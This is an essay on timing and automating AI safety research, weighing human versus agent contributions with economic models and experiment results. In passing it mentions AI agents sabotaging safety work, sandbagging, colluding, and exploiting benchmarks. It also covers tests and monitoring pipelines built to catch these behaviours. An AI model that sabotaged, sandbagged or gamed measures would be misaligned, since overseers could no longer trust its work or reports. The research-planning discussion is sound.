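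Anthropic's experiments give mixed evidence on how far results from weak models carry over to stronger ones. The August fixes also worked on somewhat larger models, but the April method made no clear difference on Claude Sonnet 4. The most important test would be on models capable of the kind of catastrophe the argument is about, and none of these models was.

Agents reduce some of the benefits of practice. If a company can run methods A and B at the same time, knowing which to try first saves little, and agents may also write the software quickly. People will still have to decide whether either method is good enough, so experience in judging such results may be the most lasting benefit. That would favour experiments in which researchers practise deciding whether a model is safe over those that only rank methods by a score.

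There may also be no distinct crunch time to prepare for. One participant pointed out that a company might gradually add and replace parts of a system made of several models and tools, and that the system could become dangerous well before anyone noticed. In that case, researchers couldn't save their main effort for crunch time, and work that helped a company recognise the danger sooner would be especially valuable.

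### Building the tools for automation now

Hobbhahn wants safety researchers to start automating their own work immediately. In 2025, he distinguished pipeline automation, in which AI carries out procedures that people designed, from research automation, in which AI also develops new ideas. He thought many pipelines were already feasible to automate but was much more sceptical about research automation. Anthropic's agents have since developed new methods on scored tasks, so his scepticism now applies mainly to open-ended work.

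One pipeline would help a company use a new model to monitor others. Before the model exists, researchers prepare tests for collusion, serious misalignment and *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly on a test). They also prepare procedures that a capable model could improve, such as automated attacks on the company's safeguards. If the new model passes the tests, the company uses it in those procedures and safety improves almost at once, much as coding tools improve on the day a better model comes out.

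He expects AI systems as good as top human researchers to overtake almost all of this work. It could still be valuable, because the aim is a head start of a few months or years while it matters. In the example of 100 results, the field finds 75 in time if agents start work in year 3, and 59 if it takes six months to get them working. Preparation that removed the delay would add 16 results, even if the agents replaced all of its code in year 4.

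Agents can also do little to shorten some delays. Hobbhahn notes that improvements in hardware and physical security can take months or years, and that a company can't change its culture overnight. A safety method that uses a large share of the company's chips needs support from its leaders, at a time when every team will want those chips. People who might need to win that support in 2028 could usefully start making their case now.

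A January 2025 estimate of how much research automation might add before AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive work assumes that such AI arrives within four years. Optimistically, developers would have one year with "3x AIs" and another with "10x AIs". *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a 3x AI as one that helps a company's AI research as much as having its employees work three times faster would, once they have had a reasonable time, such as six months, to integrate it into their work.

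The 3x AIs then add two years' worth of labour, and the 10x AIs add nine. Halving the total to allow for slow integration, safety precautions and the difficulty of speeding up safety research leaves about 5.5 years, which the estimate rounds to six. If the discovery rate is 0.1 per year and a year of labour counts as a year of search, the chance that the field fails to find a given result within the four years falls from 67% to 39%.

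About 80% of the gain comes from the 10x AIs, so most of that gain depends on whether anyone can trust them not to sabotage important safety work. If a company can safely use only the 3x AIs, it gains one effective year, and the chance of missing the result is 61%. The estimate of 5.5 years assumes that half the potential gain is lost. If preparing better tools and practices cut that loss to a quarter, the gain would rise to more than eight years.

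At the two capability levels, overall AI progress would be only roughly 1.6 and 3.2 times as fast as normal, because computing power limits what extra labour can do. METR estimates that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, which falls between the two. If the conversion is about right, the period in which AI could speed up safety research has already begun, and any missing preparation is already reducing the benefit.

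### What should people prepare?

Hobbhahn suggests that researchers write detailed proposals for agents to carry out and develop ways to measure whether the agents have succeeded. In Anthropic's August experiment, full human proposals made no detectable difference but the choice of benchmarks mattered a great deal, which gives more support to developing measures than to writing proposals. Proposals may be more useful for open-ended questions, where agents have chosen experiments badly.

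Good measures will need protection from agents that try to exploit them. A reader of Hobbhahn's post proposed treating a measure like published software, with numbered versions and a public record of every change. People and agents would try to break it, and outsiders could earn rewards for raising a score without making anything safer. Part of the test would stay secret so the developer could spot methods that succeed only on the public part. Much of this work is tedious, but a flaw in one measure could mislead thousands of agents, so fixing it early would help a lot.

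Hobbhahn also wants methods that become reliably safer as a developer spends more on computing. A funder could look for them by backing small organisations that each automate a single safety idea. In his example, $2.5 million covers $1 million for staff, $1.1 million for experiments and $400,000 for a final series of runs, each twice as expensive as the last. If safety improves predictably with spending, the funder pays for larger runs. If it doesn't, the funder closes the organisation or tries again. Funders would learn early whether a large budget could buy anything useful when time is short.

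Whoever builds these tools should ask whether someone else would have built them anyway. Anthropic has already published the code for its automated researchers. In the discussion of Hobbhahn's post, one reader thought people who want to do this work might do better at a large company, with the best models and plenty of computing power. Another, who was raising money for an independent organisation, replied that outsiders could work with every safety group, which companies probably wouldn't do. He thought the tools could take more than two years to set up. An outside group probably adds most by building tools that companies have little reason to build, such as one that lets independent researchers check a company's safety claims.

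Another reader warned that people might automate the experimental work without its theoretical foundations, which could set off a rapid cycle of AI improving AI with no theory that would still hold for a superintelligence. The reader thought automated interpretability was especially likely to do this, despite its benefits, presumably because understanding how a model works can also help people make it more powerful. Carlsmith, by contrast, expects automated experiments to help with the conceptual work. Both could be right if that help comes too late, so someone building these tools should care about which uses become possible first.

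### Older advice on when to work

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord argued that people are nearsighted about the future. Someone who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI might later find that another risk was more important, that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, or that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway. Later researchers would also know more and have better tools. Ord thought specific research done in 2014 could easily be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

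Ord also gave reasons to do some things early. A wrong course is easier to correct before people have followed it for long. Skills and better-run organisations are useful for longer if they come sooner. He thought that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of later work. Some research also has *serial depth*, meaning that each stage must be complete before the next can begin. Of these reasons, he was least sure how much serial depth mattered.

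Ord's conclusion relied on having a lot of time. In a survey of 174 experts that he cited, the median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers. With 25 to 35 years to go, he recommended spending a decade, which ended in 2024, on building up people and resources and choosing the right direction, and then doing more work on specific risks.

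If the deadline is now only a few years away, nearsightedness is a much weaker reason to wait, because researchers can experiment on systems that resemble the ones they worry about. The case for building the movement instead of doing research is also weaker. If a movement's labour grows by 20% a year, an hour spent building it becomes about 95 hours after 25 years, but only about two after four. Ord's other reason to delay, that later tools will make the work easier, has become stronger because those tools now include agents that do research.

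Serial depth may also matter more than he expected. Suppose a result requires five sequential stages that each take people six months. A team that starts now finishes in two and a half years. If the team waits for agents in year 3 and needs the result by year 4, the agents have to finish each stage in less than two and a half months. Running thousands of agents at once doesn't help if each stage depends on the one before, and their speed doesn't help much if a stage involves training a large model or watching how people use a system for several months. Projects like these are poor ones to postpone, even if agents could do every stage.

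## What is a human contribution worth once agents do most of the research?

When agents do most of the research, a person can add her own results to theirs or help them produce more. *Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research*, a forum post by Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, describes a simple model of each.

In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, and it doesn't matter who does it. Suppose the total is 1,000 researcher-years, people supply 100 a year, and agents add 900 a year from the end of year 3. The field finishes after about 3.7 years. One more researcher working for the first three years makes it finish about a day sooner. (These numbers are invented, like those in the other examples below.) Gietelink Oldenziel thinks people are assuming something like this when they say that most of the important safety work will happen at crunch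 time. Many arguments for pausing AI development also seem to depend on this assumption, since their premise is that research will go faster later.

In the multiplicative model, people direct the agents and judge their work, so what the agents achieve depends on how well people understand the problem. If a researcher directs agents that do the work of 100 people, and her better judgement makes them 10% more productive, she has added the work of ten people. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that research skill gained today could be worth ten times as much at crunch time. One reader supported this from experience, saying that he could get value from language models only on subjects he almost knew already, because only then could he notice when they had answered the wrong question. He added that the multiplier can be negative, and that a confused person with a thousand agents could do a lot of damage.

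The main reply was that companies won't be short of good supervisors for long, and that being unable to run their strongest models safely will hold them back more. On this view, human understanding still multiplies agents' work for a while. The disagreement is over how long that will last, which depends on how much of the work agents still can't do.

### The last fifth of the work

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when they speed up only part of it. The same arithmetic applies to research. If people must still do a share h of the human work behind each result, and agents do the rest without taking up anyone's time, output per human hour rises by a factor of

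1/h

however many agents there are. The table assumes that a result used to take 100 hours of human work and that a researcher works 2,000 hours a year.

| Share that people must still do | Human hours per result | Results per researcher per year |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 20 |
| 50% | 50 | 40 |
| 20% | 20 | 100 |
| 5% | 5 | 400 |
| 1% | 1 | 2,000 |
| 0% | 0 | No longer depends on her |

If a researcher must still do a fifth of the work herself, unlimited agents raise her output fivefold, so each hour she spends on that fifth supports five times as many results as an hour of research did before. Her hours become more valuable as that share shrinks, and they could be most valuable shortly before it reaches zero. Once it does, the agents can do the research without her, and she contributes only as one more searcher, which adds very little when agents are plentiful.

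Two things could change this picture. First, agents may create new work for people. In the earlier example, only 50 of the 1,000 claimed results were true. If each claim takes five hours to check, people spend 100 hours for every true result. That is as long as the research used to take by hand, so the agents have saved them no time.

The other is that there may be too few worthwhile results. A hundred researchers who each support 100 results a year could support 10,000. If only 5,000 are worth having before the deadline, half of the researchers could leave without any loss. An extra researcher would then already add nothing, even though agents still can't do the last fifth.

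The additive model may also be wrong about how agents' work adds up. *Does AI speed up research?* compares an agent to a robot that can only pick apples below a certain height. The apples out of its reach are like results in a shared blind spot. In March 2026, agents could find improvements to the best algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice didn't give two weeks' worth.

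### What economists find

Economists who study automation have found much the same pattern, and disagree about how long the constraint lasts. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the outputs of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output:

Y = (Σ Y_i^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

σ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. They set it below 1, which makes every task a "weak link", meaning that if the output of every other task were unlimited, total output would equal the output of that task. Amdahl's law is the special case where σ is 0.5, and the formula becomes 1/Σ(1/Y_i). Five tasks with an output of 1 each give a total of 0.2. Making the output of four of them unlimited raises the total to 1, again a fivefold gain.

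Jones and Tonetti estimate that American businesses would have lost 87% of their productivity growth between 1950 and 2023 if they had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 and gained only from better machines for the tasks already automated. The estimate is preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to measure which tasks had been automated. For safety research, this suggests that a new model helps most when it takes over tasks that people were still doing, and much less when it gets better at what agents already do.

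Even in the fastest of one set of economic simulations, where the whole economy automates like the computer industry, growth explodes only around 2060, once the last weak links (the unautomated tasks that hold back output) are gone. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes much of the gap between economists' modest forecasts and AI companies' enormous ones to this belief in weak links. The 2060 date is a poor guide to alignment research, because it extrapolates the computer industry's past rate of automation to the whole economy. The pattern seems more likely to carry over, with weak links holding back progress for a long time and then suddenly ceasing to.

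Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, add that people can use the time they save to do the remaining tasks better. In their model, the qualities of all the tasks multiply, so one badly done task spoils the whole product. When machines take over some of a worker's tasks, her income can rise because she spends longer on the others. A safety researcher who used to spend a fifth of her time deciding which experiment to run could spend all her time on that decision. She would get fewer results than Amdahl's law allows, but they would be better. This division of work might suit the agents of mid-2026 well, since they ran experiments competently but chose them badly.

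In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans discusses when a job improves after AI takes over 90% of it. If the work becomes cheaper or better and people want much more of it, the remaining tenth can fill the working day. Otherwise, fewer people do a smaller job. He finds the effect on wages harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker contributes more but the employer also has a better alternative to them. *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* points out that a company has more reason to adopt AI when it can automate a whole job, so jobs with few tasks are at greater risk. A researcher left with a single task would therefore be easier to replace.

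The number of people who still have work and the value of each person's work are separate questions. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) assumes that AI can do a share β of all tasks and that each job has τ core tasks drawn independently, so AI can do a whole job with probability β^τ. For jobs with five core tasks, people still fill 41% when AI can do 90% of tasks, and about 5% when it can do 99%. Near full automation, total labour income shrinks as fast as the number of these jobs, while pay per job is determined separately. A few safety researchers could therefore become very valuable while the profession as a whole matters less and less. The decline might also be more sudden than the formula implies, because safety projects tend to share their hardest tasks. For example, a model that learned to judge research well would remove the need for people in many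 projects at once.

### Which tasks are left?

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) shows that AI's effect on a research field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them, and how strong the bottlenecks are. David Africa of AISI makes one of the more detailed attempts to identify the bottlenecks in alignment research in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?* (2026), which sorts the work into four categories.

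| Type of work | Example | Forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Run a set of benchmarks on a new model | Nearly all automated within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Design a new test for sycophancy | Agents could do much of the empirical work by mid-2027 |
| Making a vague concern precise | Define deceptive alignment well enough to test for it | AI help roughly doubles output, with no larger change for 18 months |
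| Strategic judgement | Decide what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa expects agents to take over a task sooner if people can easily check the output, specify the task well and get quick feedback, and if the task has plenty of examples to train on and draws on few fields. The forecast has a mixed record. He thought well-specified mathematical work might lag behind machine learning by 6 to 12 months, but by October OpenAI was reporting results on 372 open problems. His forecast held up better for making concerns precise. One of his examples was deciding exactly what a persona is, and the agent that worked on a closely related question for the Princeton-led team a few months later failed. This is only one case, though, and Africa graded it himself.

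Developers of safety agents identify evaluation design as the bottleneck. Wen and colleagues concluded from their April experiment that the main constraint is shifting from proposing and carrying out ideas to finding measures that agents can improve without overfitting. In August, Chen and colleagues chose their benchmarks by hand, reading about 25 examples and 25 model responses before accepting each one. They also required the untrained model to score between 5% and 90%, so that it had some initial ability and room to improve. With four to six benchmarks for each of ten failures, they had roughly 2,000 to 3,000 items to read, and all 1,601 of the agents' methods depended on the benchmarks they chose.

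Somebody also has to repeat this work as models improve and old benchmarks become too easy, but agents could probably do much of the reading. Deciding whether a high score means that a model is honest is harder. Africa's categories divide evaluations similarly. Designing a new test for a familiar behaviour is open-ended technical work, while finding a usable definition of deceptive alignment belongs with the vague concerns. Humans may therefore soon be left with only the conceptual part of designing evaluations.

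People may still be needed to choose the problems. Charles Jones (2026) writes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices at lightning speed but humans must still decide which matrix to invert. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, likewise describe AI as a strong aid to design, as in predicting protein structures, and a subtler aid to generating questions. Wen and colleagues are less sure that choosing problems takes special taste. If good taste just means choosing directions that work, then trying many different directions may do as well. For example, an elegant way of modelling which labels are correct could lose to simple self-distillation. This argument is convincing when each attempt is quick and its result can be scored, but much less so when each attempt takes months or nobody can tell afterwards which direction was best.

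In the Anthropic experiments, Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have spent coming up with them. In August, agents couldn't change their short papers once they had seen the scores. Reading all 1,601 papers at 20 minutes each would take one person about 13 working weeks, but the scores identified the few worth reading. Wen and colleagues expect judging to get harder if developers reward agents only for outcomes, because the agents may find methods that work but that nobody understands. They suggest training agents to be easy to follow. Reviewers already miss errors in results that have no score, so judging those results is likely to remain a bottleneck.

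Africa thinks most of his team's research is stuck on conceptual work. By their own descriptions, three of its five programmes lack the right precise questions. An AI can suggest 20 ways to define a concern, but someone has to see which one captures what people were worried about. He knows of no good benchmark for this skill. That supports his forecast, because companies can't easily train models on something they can't score, but it also means models could get good at it without anyone noticing for a while.

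Africa also names three developments that could make his forecast wrong. New tools for checking alignment claims would move conceptual work into an easier category. Models might learn to work with diagrams and internal activity as well as text. And taste may be ordinary reasoning plus search, in which case it could improve suddenly, as language ability did.

Some decisions may stay with people even if agents would make them better. If a company releases a model that does serious harm, courts, regulators and the public will want a person to answer for it. Taking responsibility for such decisions could be the last task left to people, but it needs only a few of them, and most don't have to be researchers. The person responsible improves safety only if she correctly rejects some of the agents' recommendations.

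### Giving agents a direction

Researchers might also start work that agents can continue. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that even a hopelessly incomplete research programme can direct future AI researchers. The theory of agents and decisions might take people decades to make useful. If they understand part of it before capable AI agents arrive, they can ask the AI agents to continue. Otherwise, they will have to rely more on the AI agents to choose a direction. Defining a new research area is also one of the longest tasks in science, so AI agents will probably learn to do it late.

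A researcher could gain a lot by persuading a company to assign agents to a problem, because the agents supply the labour. Suppose she would find a particular result at a rate of 0.001 a year, and nobody else is looking for it. If the deadline is two years away, her own search has a 0.2% chance of success. If she instead persuades a company to assign 1,000 independent agents, each with a rate of 0.0001 a year, the chance is 18%. If she has a one-in-ten chance of persuading the company, her overall chance of success is 1.8%, nine times as high as by searching herself. The true gain is smaller, because those agents would have found something else if she hadn't asked for them.

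In the discussion of Nesov's post, Charbel-Raphaël thought short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful. It takes time away from testing existing models or working on policy, and a mistaken programme could mislead future agents. Anthropic's August experiment is also discouraging because full human proposals made no difference, although it used well-studied failures and Nesov has almost unexplored areas in mind.

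Nikola Jurkovic pointed out that agents will only follow a research direction if company leaders choose it or defer to agents that choose it. He concluded that researchers should work on being credible and on explaining clearly how their research would help. John Wentworth disagreed, because outsiders can already use nearly the best models for any research they like. Others replied that companies have far more computing power and might stop selling their strongest models. Events in 2026 support both sides. OpenAI's October mathematics work came from a model the public couldn't use, but outsiders can run Anthropic's published research code on any model they have access to. Outsiders can therefore pursue a direction that needs a few hundred agent-hours without a company's approval, though they would probably need approval for one that requires large training runs.

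### How replaceable is one person?

Even if agents still need human researchers, any particular researcher may be easy to replace. If the remaining human tasks keep 100 people busy and 500 can do them, losing one researcher reduces output only by the difference between her work and that of the best person who was left out. If only 50 can do them, her departure reduces the field's output by 2%, but the lost work is worth less than her average work because the others will drop their least important projects to cover for her. The multiplicative model can therefore be right about researchers as a group and still greatly overstate what most of them contribute individually.

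Autor and Thompson (2025) argue in *Expertise* that the effect of automation on a job depends on whether the remaining tasks need more or less expertise than the ones automated. If they need more, fewer people qualify, so wages rise while employment falls. Automating the routine coding in safety research leaves tasks that need more judgement, which should make experienced researchers harder to replace.

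But agents also open the field to people who couldn't write the code. Africa expects academic mathematicians, theorists and senior cognitive scientists to become much more productive. A philosopher who is good at making vague concerns precise no longer needs an engineer to test them. These newcomers compete with existing researchers for the tasks that agents leave to humans, and might be better at some of them. This is good for the field, but it lowers the counterfactual value of each existing researcher.

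Africa recommends that funders stop paying for people who mainly implement experiments and instead back researchers with good judgement, though he isn't confident about how many to hire. Jurkovic thinks AI companies might for a time be eager to hire experts to supervise large numbers of agents, and that people without recognised credentials or good relations with a company would be less likely to get those jobs. If so, some of the people best able to do the remaining work may not get to do it.

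### When should people stop?

A 2025 discussion on the forum LessWrong was about when people should give up on careers in technical safety research. Its premise was that someone can build an AI that does alignment research safely and well enough to make human efforts obsolete. Most of the value people could still add would then come from getting companies to build it, use it for alignment research and act on its findings before they build something they can't control. There would be few jobs managing fleets of agents, and companies probably shouldn't give those jobs to beginners.

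Training new researchers should stop earlier than human research does, because trainees contribute only after they finish. How much earlier depends on which model is right. If people must do 20% of the work next year, 10% the year after, 5% in the third year and nothing from then on, a researcher's work in those three years is worth 5, 10 and 20 years of work today, or 35 in total. A newcomer who trains for the first year can still contribute 30 of those 35 years, while someone who trains for all three contributes nothing.

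An experienced researcher who leaves a year too early loses 20 of the 35, while staying a year too long loses her only a year of other work. She therefore has good reason to leave late, as long as she is one of the people whose judgement agents still need. If the additive model is closer to the truth, or she is easy to replace, her later years are worth little and she can leave much sooner.

Watching for signs in each kind of work is more useful than waiting for a single date. The table lists a possible sign for each kind and the evidence as of late 2026.

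| Human task | Sign that agents no longer need people for it | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing fixes for well-measured failures | Teams do equally well without a human idea | Seen in August, on benchmark scores |
| Designing evaluations | Agents' benchmarks predict the results of independent audits as well as human ones do | Anthropic's two main experiments didn't test this |
| Choosing experiments | Experts who don't know the author rate agents' choices as highly as people's | Agents chose badly on two open-ended questions |
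| Judging results | When people overrule agents, later evidence stops favouring the people | AI reviewers raised many of the experts' objections to two papers |
| Making vague concerns precise | Agents' definitions lead to tests that keep working on new models | Little evidence, and no good benchmark |

A sign that agents can replace human researchers should hold for several models and on more than one kind of measure before anyone acts on it. In August, benchmark scores didn't reveal that an ordinary team had missed a much safer way to reduce power seeking. Hiring is a poor sign, because a company might dismiss its safety researchers to save money long before agents can replace them. The time people spend on each result is more informative, provided they still check the work properly. If that time keeps falling and the results hold up, the human share of the work is shrinking.

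Based on the top row, someone who mainly proposes fixes for well-measured failures should probably already be moving to the kind of work in another row. If she can't, she may do more good by pressing companies to run agents on safety research and use the findings, since agents that can do the research can't make a company act on it.
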